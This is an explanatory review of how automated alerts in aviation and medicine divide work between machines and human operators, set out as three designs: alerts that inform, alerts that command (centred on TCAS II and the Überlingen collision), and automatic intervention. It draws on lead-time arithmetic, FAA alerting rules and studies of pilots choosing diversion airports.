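# Designing automated alerts that support human operators rather than replace them

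## What an automated alert does, and what it can leave to people

An automated alert is a signal from a machine to a person that a dangerous or abnormal condition exists or is developing. The person who receives the alert and is responsible for the outcome is usually called the operator, and may be a pilot, air traffic controller, driver, plant operator or clinician. *ATC Signaling Systems* (Ruskin, Corvin and Rice, 2020), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes the purpose of an alert as attracting the operator's attention so that he or she can intervene before harm occurs.

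Designers disagree about how much of the work of intervening to leave to a person. An informing alert, such as an oil pressure light, reports a condition and leaves the choice of action to the operator. A commanding alert, such as the cockpit warning "pull up", tells the operator which action to take. With automatic intervention, the system acts without waiting for anyone, as when a car brakes by itself.

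### From sensor to response

For example, an air traffic controller receives a conflict alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. The controller is already watching the traffic and issuing instructions to keep aircraft apart. The alert adds an independent check, because the controller can miss a developing conflict. Human attention is selective, as EUROCONTROL (2017), the European air traffic management organisation, points out in its guidelines for these alerts.

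It starts with sensing. Ground radar interrogates a transponder on each aircraft, and the reply carries the aircraft's altitude. An aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude will never set off a conflict alert, and the alert works better with altitude reports in steps of 25 feet than in steps of 100. Next comes prediction: software projects both flight paths forward, far enough to give up to two minutes' warning. The software then compares the predicted distance between the aircraft with a threshold. If the distance is too small, the system signals, typically by highlighting the two aircraft on the controller's screen. (Simpler alerts skip the prediction. An oil pressure alert only has to compare a reading with a limit.)

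People do the rest of the work after the alert. The controller has to notice the signal, perhaps while talking to a third aircraft, and then work out which two aircraft are involved, how they came to converge, and whether one of them is about to turn away anyway. The controller chooses an action that does not create a new conflict with another aircraft and gives the instruction by radio. The pilots then have to notice the instruction, understand it and act on it. EUROCONTROL draws the process as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the air, with fixed and variable delays. An aircraft changes its path only at the end of this process, and a large aircraft takes a while to do so.

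All of this has to fit into the lead time, which is the time between the alert and the moment when nobody can avoid the harm any longer. An alert can succeed only if

lead time > time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act + time for the vehicle or process to respond

For the sum to be correct, the lead time must be measured up to the moment by which the aircraft must already have moved apart. If it is measured instead to the last moment when starting a manoeuvre would still work, the final term drops out and the lead time is shorter by that amount.

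In an invented example, a conflict alert appears 60 seconds before two aircraft would meet. The controller takes 5 seconds to notice it, 10 to understand the situation, 5 to choose an instruction and 10 to transmit it. The crew need 8 seconds to understand the instruction and start a turn, and the aircraft needs 15 to move clear. The total is 53 seconds, which leaves 7 to spare. If the controller is in the middle of another call and notices the alert 10 seconds later, the total is 63 seconds and the aircraft meet, even though the sensor, the prediction and the signal were all correct and everyone responded sensibly.

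The time each step takes varies, so a design that works for average times can fail in a fair share of real encounters. In a white paper on alerts for runway collisions, *Framework for Evaluation of Human-System Issues with ASDE-X*, Parasuraman, Hansman and Bussolari (2002) therefore proposed simulating human and system response times as probability distributions and judging the performance of the whole system, including the controllers and pilots. They thought that where the underlying logic was wrong, interface design could at best provide a "band aid".

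*Collision alerting system evaluation methodology for ground vehicles* (Kuchar, 1997) combines models of a road vehicle's sensors, its dynamics and the human response. The resulting curve shows how many unnecessary alerts a designer must accept for a given reduction in collisions, and the designer uses it to choose the alert threshold. This trade-off is hard to avoid because alerting earlier, which gives people more time to respond, requires predicting further ahead, where predictions are worse.

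### False, nuisance and missed alerts

A false alert reports a condition that does not exist. A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules but requires no action from the operator. A missed alert occurs when a dangerous condition exists but the system gives no alert.

Sources define false and nuisance alerts differently, which causes some confusion. The FAA's advisory circular for aircraft designers, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), uses "false" only for alerts that result from a failure of the alerting system or its sensor. If a working system predicts a conflict between two aircraft that would have passed safely, the alert is false in the broader sense because no conflict was coming, but the FAA's definition makes it a nuisance alert because nothing failed. Anyone comparing false alert rates from different sources needs to check which definition each source uses.

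Ruskin and colleagues give the example of a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast. The detector has worked, because there is smoke, but people call this a false alarm because they think of the detector as a fire alarm. Ruskin and colleagues also take the operator's actions into account. They count an alert as false if the controller has already dealt with the problem, and as a nuisance if the controller has noticed the problem and is still managing it. The signal can be identical in both cases. The difference is in the controller's mind, and the software usually has no data on that.

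A more sensitive threshold reduces missed alerts but adds false ones. Because dangerous events are rare, even an accurate system can give more false alerts than true ones. Late alerts are a separate problem, because the system has detected a real danger but the operator can do no more about it than if there had been no alert.

### Warning, caution and advisory

Regulators specify much of the signalling step for airliners. The US certification rule, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sorts flight deck alerts into three levels by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. The rule took effect in its present form in January 2011.

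| Level | Crew awareness | Crew response | Colour | Attention-getting cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediate | Immediate | Red | At least two senses |
| Caution | Immediate | Subsequent | Amber or yellow | At least two senses |
| Advisory | Needed, but not at once | Possibly, later | Any except red or green | Usually one sense |

Under the two-senses requirement, a warning or caution light must be accompanied by a sound, a voice or a vibration. Crews must be able to acknowledge and silence these cues, unless the rules require them to be continuous. Alerts at every level must give the crew the information they need to identify the condition and decide what action to take, if any, and must disappear when the condition ends. Designers must also minimise the effects of false and nuisance alerts. They must provide a way to suppress the attention-getting part of an alert from a failed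 system, but it must not be a control that a pilot could operate by accident or out of habit.

The colours drew the most concern from the manufacturers and others who commented on the proposal. In its final rule, also titled *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA turned down Airbus's request for more freedom to use red on failure flags. Some of those flags would have needed an immediate response and others would not, and the FAA reasoned that a red flag with two meanings would slow pilots down. In the inequality, that is a longer time to understand. The agency gave way on amber, which Boeing and Airbus wanted to keep using for advisories. They argued that no known incident or accident had happened because a crew couldn't tell an advisory from a caution.

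The names of alerts can be misleading. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on airliners, issues "traffic advisories" and "resolution advisories", but neither is an advisory as the rule defines the term. The FAA's circular treats a traffic advisory as a caution and a resolution advisory as a time-critical warning, the most urgent kind of alert. In the air traffic control taxonomy that Ruskin and colleagues adopt, however, a "warning" is usually a permanent written notice of an unchanging hazard.

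The three levels rank alerts by urgency and don't determine whether an alert should inform or command. Fire and terrain warnings are both red, but a fire warning can simply report a fire, while a terrain warning orders the crew to pull up. Greater urgency does favour commands, though. For most alerts, the crew find the right action in a checklist, which some aircraft display automatically. For time-critical warnings, the FAA asks for spoken words that prompt an immediate, instinctive correction, with instructions where necessary. The crew should not have to look at anything else first.

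### Four functions and three positions

In 1997, people usually used a single scale to describe how far a machine had taken over. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces a well-known ten-level scale from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At the fourth level, the computer suggests one action. At the fifth, it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at the sixth, it allows the human a limited time to veto it. At the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the human. The scale is useful for identifying who makes the final decision, but it gives little information about who gathered the information or interpreted it.

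Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, split the question up. They distinguish four functions that a designer can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anything from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can combine different degrees. The three positions on alerts then look like this:

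| Function | Informing alert | Commanding alert | Automatic intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | System | System | System |
| Analysing it | System, then operator | System | System |
| Choosing an action | Operator | System | System |
| Carrying it out | Operator | Operator | System |

The top row is the same in all three columns because even an alert that only informs relies on a machine to sense the danger and judge that it is worth mentioning. Designers therefore choose separately for each function whether to support or replace the operator. Combinations other than the three shown are also possible. Cruise control, for example, automates the last function but leaves the choice to the driver, who sets the speed that the car holds. A single function can also be automated to different degrees. The National Research Council contrasts the Airbus A320 with the MD-11 and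 the Boeing 777. A320 pilots cannot override the aircraft's protection against leaving the safe flight envelope except by turning off certain flight control computers, while crews of the other two can push through softer limits.

Moving functions to the machine saves time. In the invented example, a command would save the controller the 5 seconds spent choosing and perhaps much of the 10 seconds spent understanding. Automatic intervention on board would reduce the total to little more than the 15 seconds that the aircraft itself takes.

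Each later function of an alert depends on the earlier ones. In November 2010 an engine on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, failed after take-off from Singapore, and debris damaged many of the aircraft's systems. *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017) describes how the crew responded to many alerts over more than 90 minutes. The alerting system often directed them to repeat actions they had already taken, while a fuel leak put the aircraft increasingly out of balance. Eventually they set the listed actions aside, worked out what was still functioning, and landed safely. The system could propose an action for each fault but could not assess the faults together, so it had automated the choice of action further than its analysis could support.

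A system can also take over a person's task without any change to its software. EUROCONTROL recommends that air traffic services leave the conflict alert out when they calculate how much traffic a controller can handle. If managers counted on the alert, they could assign a controller more aircraft than one person can monitor unaided, and the controller would then depend on a backup system for part of the monitoring.

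The four functions are better for describing a design than for predicting what people will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with an earlier critic that models of this kind may not describe behaviour in complex real systems, and that the gap between prediction and observation can be frustrating. Designers can decide which functions go to the alert and which to people, but they need evidence to know how well each will perform them. Most of the dispute between the three positions is about that performance.

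An informing alert works only if the operator notices it, understands it and has enough time left to work out a response. Advocates of commands and of automatic intervention doubt that operators reliably meet these conditions. A commanding alert requires less thought but more trust, because the crew must act on an instruction they may have no time to check, from a system that may have given false alerts before. People may also stop watching while the system is silent. If they do, the system has replaced them at acquiring information, whatever the designer intended, and nobody is watching when it fails to alert. A further question is whether any of these designs has reduced accidents.

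## The case for informing the operator and leaving the decision to them

By 1980, microprocessors had made it possible to automate much of what airline pilots did by hand. In *Flight-Deck Automation*, a NASA memorandum, Wiener and Curry (1980) thought designers should now ask whether they should automate a function rather than whether they could. They credited the ground proximity warning system, which alerts crews who are about to fly into terrain, with a dramatic fall in such accidents. But they doubted that automating a function always made the whole system safer, and they expected some decisions to stay with the crew permanently.

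When a flight cannot reach its destination, the captain has to choose another airport. The captain weighs the weather, the runway, the terrain, the cost of fuel and the facilities for passengers and maintenance, and these often conflict. Wiener and Curry predicted that equipment would process the information and present the alternatives, but that the captain would still choose. Their reasons were the complexity of the decision and the cost of the software, as well as legal liability and social pressure, which have little to do with whether the captain or the equipment would choose better.

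### Why the decision should stay with a person

In *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, also written for NASA, Billings (1991) turned this caution into a design philosophy. He defined human-centred automation as automation that works cooperatively with human operators in pursuit of stated objectives. He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the flight. To command it they must be involved in it, which requires information about it. Because automation can fail, pilots must also be able to monitor it, and it must normally behave predictably so that they can spot abnormal behaviour. The automation should monitor the pilots too, and each needs information about the other's goals.

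One reason to leave the decision to operators is that they know things that sensors don't detect. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, give the example of a marathon runner in hospital whose resting heart rate is below the alarm threshold, so the alarm keeps going off. The sensor is accurate, but a nurse can learn by asking that the patient runs marathons. Wiener and Curry likewise thought people were clearly better than any automatic monitor at noticing that a colleague was incapacitated or behaving strangely.

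Billings put more weight on responsibility. US regulations give the pilot in command essentially unlimited authority because the pilot answers for the safety of the flight. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to hold operators responsible for actions they could not have controlled, but designers can create this situation unintentionally. Jalaeian and colleagues point out that operators will still be held responsible when they are too busy with other tasks to follow what the automation is doing. The argument from responsibility doesn't show that pilots decide better than software would, and regulators could change the rules.

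Operators may also face cases that designers did not foresee. Billings cited the United Airlines DC-10 that crash-landed at Sioux City in 1989 after a catastrophic engine failure. He argued that people can reason by analogy when experience doesn't cover a problem, while computers could do so only in narrow, well-understood domains. He was describing the computers of 1991, and this part of his argument weakens as software gets better at unfamiliar problems. But the crew of Qantas Flight 32 still faced this difficulty in 2010, when their alerting system had a response for each fault but none for the combination.

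An automatic action can also lead to the human error it is meant to prevent. Wiener and Curry describe a Nord 262, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that detects a loss of engine power and feathers the propeller, turning the blades edge-on to the airflow. The device was meant to stop crews from shutting down the wrong engine in a hurry. A broken hose in the sensing mechanism triggered it on the right engine, although that engine had not lost power. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and people died when the aircraft ditched in the Pacific. This is a single accident, and it doesn't show how many wrong shutdowns the device had prevented.

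### People and machines as one team

David Woods and others study what they call joint cognitive systems, judging a person and a machine by how well they perform together. In December 2025, Jalaeian and colleagues condensed research in this tradition into fourteen heuristics for designers. These cover detecting events, making sense of them, adapting, shifting between perspectives and coordinating.

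Two of the heuristics apply directly to alerts. "Defer to people" means that users must be able to take full control and that the machine's output should not unduly sway their judgement. The other is to use the "minimum viable" assertiveness, because a more assertive technology does more damage when it is wrong. On the seven-degree scale of assertiveness, a technology can do nothing, display information, highlight some of it, recommend, interrupt until the user acknowledges, stop all work until some condition is met, or take over.

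This scale combines how much an alert interrupts the operator with how much it directs their decision. The distinction between informing and commanding concerns only the second. A pop-up that reports a patient's falling blood pressure only informs the doctor, but it ranks above a quiet recommendation at the side of the screen because the doctor must dismiss it before carrying on. A designer can therefore leave the whole decision to the operator and still make the alert very disruptive.

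The heuristics began with a review of 120 articles. Eight practitioners tried a first version on five designs, and after revisions another thirteen each used the heuristics to evaluate two technologies. This tested whether designers could understand and apply the heuristics, but not whether operators perform better with the resulting systems. Jalaeian and colleagues call for practical evaluations.

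### Showing what a failure means for the flight

The simplest way to inform an operator is with a status display, which shows the condition of a system or its surroundings. But the operator may need several steps of reasoning to turn that information into something they can use. A pilot who learns that the ice protection has failed still has to work out which clouds the aircraft must now avoid, and whether the planned route goes through them.

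In *Elevated Levels of Automation for Aircraft System & Flight Plan Management*, a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, Reitsma (2025) designed displays that take those steps for the pilot. They show how a failure or a change in the weather affects which airspace and routes remain open to the aircraft, on a map, in a vertical view and against time and speed. Another display lists what the aircraft's systems can still do.

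Reitsma tested the displays with 32 airline pilots in four scenarios. The pilots made better-informed decisions and took a more active part in replanning, though they did not necessarily decide faster. The new displays helped with weather warnings, for example, by drawing the hazardous area on the map. The standard messages describe the area by its coordinates, and pilots using current displays sometimes misplaced it and so overlooked options.

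The displays also coloured airports and airspace, and some pilots showed automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking other available evidence. They avoided an airport or area without fully understanding why the system had marked it, even though they had not been instructed to avoid it. A warning colour on a map can have much the same effect as an instruction.

### Helping before the decision is due

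Designers can also have systems start informing operators earlier. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) tested this on the choice of a diversion airport, a decision that Wiener and Curry had expected to stay with the captain. Thirty-two professional pilots from four German airlines each flew a simulated Airbus A320 alone, with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

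Eight pilots used each of four versions. The baseline showed the plain table once an emergency had begun. The recommendation version ranked the airports for that type of emergency and marked up to three as the best. The continuous version was on throughout the flight and never recommended anything. It highlighted possible problems in yellow or red and adjusted the highlights when the pilot entered an emergency. For instance, a crosswind of 16 knots might not matter until an engine fails. The fourth version gave continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency. The recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula that used no machine learning.

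In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight bound for Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real event the scenario was based on, Hanover had filled up. The system had no data on traffic, and the experimenters had told the pilots that it used nothing outside the table.

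| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved over the baseline in the engine failure scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | n/a |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Only the recommendation group differed significantly from the baseline. Its pilots were six times as likely as the baseline pilots to fall into the trap, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 39, so the direction of the effect is much better supported than its size. With eight pilots to a group, the figures for the other two versions could easily be due to chance. The pilots' comments as they worked are more informative. In the recommendation group, the two who thought of the traffic had both ignored the recommendations and come up with their own options.

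This agrees with older work on flight planning. Layton, Smith and McCoy reported in 1994 that poor suggestions from planning tools misled pilots. In 1997, Smith and colleagues compared three increasingly automated versions of such a tool. Zhang and colleagues cite that study among the earlier evidence that recommendations encourage people to rely on a system too much.

Continuous support also had a bias. It marked slightly wet runways in red, including Berlin's, although the pilots considered them safe. Baseline pilots saw the same runway reports without the colour and commented on them briefly or not at all. Many pilots with highlights found the red hard to ignore, and one admitted looking at Hanover because of it.

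Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support, but they did not. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with each of the three versions than at baseline, though the saving from recommendations alone fell just short of conventional significance, and the three versions did not differ reliably from one another. In another scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, again just short of significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked out Casablanca in case something urgent happened, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots with recommendations alone had to check the recommendation first.

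Early support lets operators do part of the work of understanding before the alert, which shortens the time to understand in the lead-time inequality. This works only if the preparation fits the emergency. After the engine failure, the pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved on and what they knew about the nearby airports was out of date. Before the Hamburg closure, they had mostly prepared for an urgent landing, but they needed a convenient airport near Hamburg.

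### Commenting on the operator's own plan

A critiquing system waits for the operator to form a plan, compares the plan with its own data and rules, and raises an alert only where it finds a conflict. The operator has to think about the problem before seeing the system's assessment. Guerlain and colleagues tested such a system in blood banks in 1999. Billings wanted flight computers to do more to catch errors in the navigation data that pilots type in. Some of these errors have serious effects long afterwards.

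Several pilots in the diversion experiment used the recommendations to critique their own choices without being asked to. They chose an airport first, then checked whether the system recommended the same one. Others edited the system's criteria until it recommended their choice, which is a poor check. One pilot reconsidered his choice after he tried this and couldn't get the system to recommend it.

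Some pilots proposed building the delay into the design, and likened it to how a good crew works. If a captain names a favourite airport at once, the first officer will tend to agree, and any mistake goes uncorrected. Laboratory studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues give the idea some support. People engage more with a problem if they see a recommendation only after making an initial decision. But they also like the system less and have no help while making that first decision.

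A critique has to start from what the operator intends, which the machine may not have information about. Billings saw that inaction is the hardest case, because the machine cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has failed to act.

### What pilots and trauma team leaders ask for

In interviews after the diversion experiment, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's main value was a quick overview of a lot of information, which even the baseline version gave them. Seventeen found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the highlights, which one pilot called "less patronizing". But the highlights had steered some of the same pilots towards Hanover, so there is reason for some caution about the pilots' preferences.

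The pilots' questions were mostly practical. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what a figure covered, for example whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. Far fewer asked how the system arrived at its recommendations. *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness* (Storath, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier, smaller project in which pilots saw two prototypes, one that gave unobtrusive hints and one that ranked the airports. The pilots seemed to prefer the hints. They also refused to work out how far to trust a tool in the middle of an emergency, and expected someone to have guaranteed its reliability beforehand. If pilots won't make that judgment during an emergency, an explanation attached to a recommendation comes too late to be of much use.

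In *Pop-Up Alerts are the Bane of My Existence*, researchers showed 11 leaders of paediatric trauma teams four mock-ups of alerts on a tablet checklist. The leaders liked alerts that appeared before the patient arrived, when they still had attention to spare and could, for instance, get blood ready for a transfusion. Five liked a banner across the top of the screen because it did not get in the way, but others worried that they would ignore it. Pop-ups divided the leaders most. One liked being forced to dismiss the alert, while another called pop-ups "the bane of my existence".

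Several leaders wanted to see the measurements behind an alert so they could judge how seriously to take it. But one emergency physician wanted to be told what to do, with an alert that said "provide blood" instead of one that predicted an "increased risk of needing blood". They were all reacting to pictures of alerts, and the study did not measure whether any of the designs improved care.

### Too much work at the worst moment

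The main objection to informing is that it leaves the operator to search for and diagnose the problem when they are busiest. Much of the evidence for this objection comes from supporters of informing. Wiener and Curry counted 188 warnings and caution alerts on the Boeing 707 and 455 on the later 747. A single fault could set off many of them, some superfluous and some misleading. Pilots facing something unusual also tend to deal with one task at a time. One pilot in the diversion study said that a crew could spend hours on the airline's decision procedure when they had only half an hour of fuel. Crews then go with their gut feeling, often with poor results in this pilot's view.

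The reply is that the information should come earlier and be more specific. Billings suggested showing pilots the trend in a reading before it reaches the level where they must act. He also thought less information was generally better than more, if it was the right information for the circumstances. Reitsma's maps and the continuous hints in the diversion study are attempts to do this, and both seem to have helped.

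Earlier information and more specific information both have drawbacks, though. Early information is often incomplete. Four of the trauma team leaders warned that alerts before the patient arrives would suffer because the patient's age, vital signs and level of consciousness are often unknown or wrong at that stage. To give more specific information, the machine has to do more of the interpreting, and the red runways show how easily an interpretation can push operators towards one option. A designer who keeps making the information more specific will end up with something close to a recommendation.

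Lack of time is a more serious limit on this approach. Choosing a diversion airport takes minutes, which is why it was possible to save 80 or 100 seconds. None of these experiments tested operators who had only seconds to act. Billings wrote that designers have to use automation when a task is so urgent that people may be unable to perform it effectively.

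## The case for telling the operator exactly what to do

Two airliners closing at 600 knots cover the last 5 nautical miles between them in 30 seconds. In that time, each crew has to find the other aircraft, judge where it is going, choose an escape maneuver and begin it. Supporters of alerts that give commands want the machine to choose the maneuver, because people choose slowly and inconsistently under this pressure and have no time to recover from a bad choice.

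Pilots originally avoided collisions just by looking out of the window. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) explains that a pilot who sees another aircraft may still not avoid it, because the pilot may see it too late or misjudge its motion, or it may manoeuvre in a way that makes the pilot's evasive action ineffective. In 1978 a Boeing 727 and a Cessna collided over San Diego, killing 144 people. The Boeing's crew were supposed to keep clear of the Cessna by sight, and the Cessna had left its assigned path.

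A display of nearby traffic only partly solves this. An airliner's display can misplace another aircraft's direction by up to 30 degrees, and it doesn't show what the other crew intends or what a controller has just told them. Even with a perfect display, the right choice for one crew would depend on what the other crew chooses. If each crew chose at random between climbing and descending, they would go the same way half the time. Computers on the two aircraft can coordinate the choice by radio in about a second.

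One version of the system, TCAS I, gives pilots traffic advisories but leaves any manoeuvre to them, so it cannot coordinate with the other aircraft. European regulators have never required it. Since the early 2000s, regulators worldwide have required collision avoidance systems that issue commands, and at least 25,000 aircraft now carry one such system, TCAS II.

### How TCAS II arrives at a command

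TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft for their altitude about once a second, as ground radar does. The software calculates each aircraft's range from the delay before its reply, and uses successive replies to work out how fast the range is shrinking and how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending. It ignores the autopilot settings and the controller's instructions to stay independent of them, but it depends entirely on the other aircraft's transponder. In 2006 the transponder on an Embraer business jet stopped working over Brazil without the crew noticing. As a result, the jet collided with a Boeing 737, killing all 154 people on the Boeing, even though both aircraft had TCAS II.

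The software then estimates how long remains until the aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = range ÷ closing speed

An alert at a fixed distance would give a crew much less warning of a military jet than of a light aircraft. In 1956, the American scientist John Morrel proposed measuring the danger in time instead. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 5/600 of an hour, or 30 seconds, before they meet.

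Simple division works badly when aircraft close slowly. Two aircraft 1.2 nautical miles apart and closing at 60 knots have 72 seconds by this formula, but a slight turn by either could bring them together much sooner. TCAS II therefore shortens the range before dividing:

modified time = (range − D² ÷ range) ÷ closing speed

D is a safety distance that increases with altitude. For resolution advisories above 20,000 feet, it is 1.1 nautical miles, which cuts the 72 seconds to less than 12. The fast pair's time falls only from 30 seconds to 28.5.

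The aircraft must also be close in altitude, or be about to reach the same altitude, before the system alerts. A filter removes most cases in which they will pass well to one side of each other. The time limits and the vertical separation that the system aims for depend on altitude:

| Own altitude | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory | Vertical separation sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 ft above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds | 300 ft |
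| 2,350 ft above ground to 5,000 ft | 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 300 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 350 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 45 seconds | 30 seconds | 400 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 48 seconds | 35 seconds | 600 ft |

The TCAS II traffic advisory is an informing alert that prepares the crew for a commanding one. It prompts them to look for the other aircraft, but they must not manoeuvre yet because doing so could create a conflict. If the danger persists at cruising altitude, the commanding alert, called a resolution advisory, follows about 13 seconds later, although a sudden manoeuvre can trigger it with much less notice or with no traffic advisory at all.

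The software chooses a direction by projecting two paths for its own aircraft, one climbing and one descending at 1,500 feet per minute. It normally picks the path that leaves more vertical distance between the two aircraft, and avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can. It then selects the mildest instruction that achieves the required separation, often "Level off, level off". It repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the instruction.

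Both projections assume a pilot who waits 5 seconds and then changes the vertical speed with a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. Starting from level flight, such a pilot climbs about 710 feet within 35 seconds, while one who waits 10 seconds climbs only about 590. If the two aircraft began at the same altitude and the other stayed level, the slower pilot's separation would be just short of the 600 feet sought. For a reversed or strengthened command, the assumed delay is only 2.5 seconds.

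Near the ground, a command that correctly avoids another aircraft could fly the crew into terrain or distract them at a critical moment. TCAS II therefore stops commanding descents below about 1,100 feet above the ground and issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000. It still issues traffic advisories, though without the voice below about 500 feet, so during the last part of an approach it only informs the crew. The airliner and army helicopter that collided near Washington in January 2025, an accident since simulated with ACAS X, were too low for resolution advisories. Terrain warnings also take precedence over TCAS II at any height.

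### Why both crews have to comply

In about 80% of encounters that lead to a resolution advisory, only one aircraft receives one. When both do, the first to select a direction transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above", and the second takes the opposite direction. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the one with the higher transponder address reverses. EUROCONTROL calls the word "coordination" slightly misleading because the aircraft exchange announcements and do not negotiate.

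The scheme relies on both crews following the system's commands. If one crew does the opposite, the second aircraft's manoeuvre may take it towards the first, and the risk of collision can be greater than if the disobedient crew had carried no TCAS. This nearly caused a collision near Yaizu in Japan in January 2001. A controller told a Boeing 747 to descend just as its TCAS commanded a climb. Its crew followed the controller, while the crew of an approaching DC-10 descended as their TCAS had commanded. Violent last-moment manoeuvres prevented the collision but injured 100 people.

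On 1 July 2002 the same kind of conflict killed 71 people. A Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 were converging over Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS II commanded the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller, who did not know about either command, told the Tupolev to descend. Its crew obeyed the controller, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, and both aircraft descended until they collided.

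EUROCONTROL was still preparing a bulletin on this danger when the collision happened. *ACAS Bulletin 1* (Law, 2002) described incidents in which crews had responded poorly to resolution advisories, including one in which a controller gave an instruction in the opposite direction, and urged all crews to follow the advisories.

Überlingen is good evidence for machine commands in one respect, because the two commands TCAS issued were compatible. The problem was that the Tupolev's crew also received commands from the controller, whose information did not include the TCAS advisories. A crew in that position may reasonably assume that the controller has all the relevant information.

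The software also contributed. The version in use could reverse a command if a crew did not follow it, but failed to do so when two aircraft climbed or descended together within 100 feet of each other. In the five years after Überlingen, analysts found eight more such cases in European airspace. Version 7.1, which Europe has required since December 2015, detects the problem and reverses the command given to the crew that is complying, provided at least 10 seconds have passed since the first command and at least 4 remain before closest approach.

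The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it contradicts the controller, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never manoeuvre against the advisory. Stall, wind shear and terrain warnings take precedence over it. Once the crew report "TCAS RA", the controller must stop trying to change the aircraft's path and is no longer responsible for keeping it clear of the other aircraft. Until the crew find time to report this, the controller may still be giving instructions. Some countries therefore send the advisory straight to the controller's screen, though the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, has not published procedures for this.

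This is very different from Billings's pilot in command, who had authority because he or she was responsible. In guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, the FAA warns that a crew who don't respond to an advisory "effectively" take responsibility for safe separation. The pilot can still refuse the machine's command, but has very little chance of judging in time whether to do so.

### How often crews follow the command

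*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (EUROCONTROL, 2022) provides the newest large set of operational figures. It analyzes radar recordings of core European airspace over 12 months in the late 2010s, covering about nine million flight hours and 1,242 first resolution advisories. Among advisories that required action and lasted at least 8 seconds, crews were following 55% correctly after 8 seconds and 54% after 12. In the rest, they responded too weakly, too strongly, in the wrong direction or not at all.

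Stricter scoring gives a worse result. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, report that crews followed only 38% of advisories and did the opposite or did not follow them in 58% of cases. A joint reminder from the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, puts opposite responses alone at 34%. The 55% figure is the fairer measure of what pilots did because it allows for the time a descending aircraft needs before it can climb. Some of the "opposite" responses were probably aircraft that had not yet changed direction. Drozdowski and Michalski found a marked improvement after 12 seconds, but crews were still flying almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

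These failures seldom led to a very close pass, and only 1.1% of the encounters ended with the aircraft within 400 feet vertically and 0.4 nautical miles horizontally. When the advisory came, the aircraft in more than two-thirds of European cases still had the separation that controllers must maintain. Many crews were climbing or descending fast towards a level where they meant to stop anyway. Most crews in the data were therefore in no great danger, and it is hard to say whether they would comply better in a real emergency.

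Pilots get little practice responding to resolution advisories outside the simulator. Airline data suggest that a short-haul fleet gets one about every 3,000 flights, compared with a traffic advisory about every 14. EUROCONTROL lists the main reasons for wrong responses as misunderstanding the display or the spoken words, giving priority to the controller's instructions, and trying to avoid the other aircraft by eye. A pilot who relies on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft. OPSGROUP, a pilots' operations group, says that crews near their maximum altitude also worry that the aircraft cannot make the climb. The official advice is to respond as well as they can, even if the response is weak.

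In *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, Morast (2026) blames startle, the urge to check the alert against other information, and the habit of waiting for a controller. Morast argues for fitting ADS-B In, a more precise display of surrounding traffic, so that crews see conflicts before TCAS intervenes. Morast refers to "our trials" of that equipment and so may not be neutral, but the diversion experiments also suggest that earlier information helps. The article's other example supports giving commands. In the summer of 2026, two passenger aircraft came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta, and following TCAS kept them apart.

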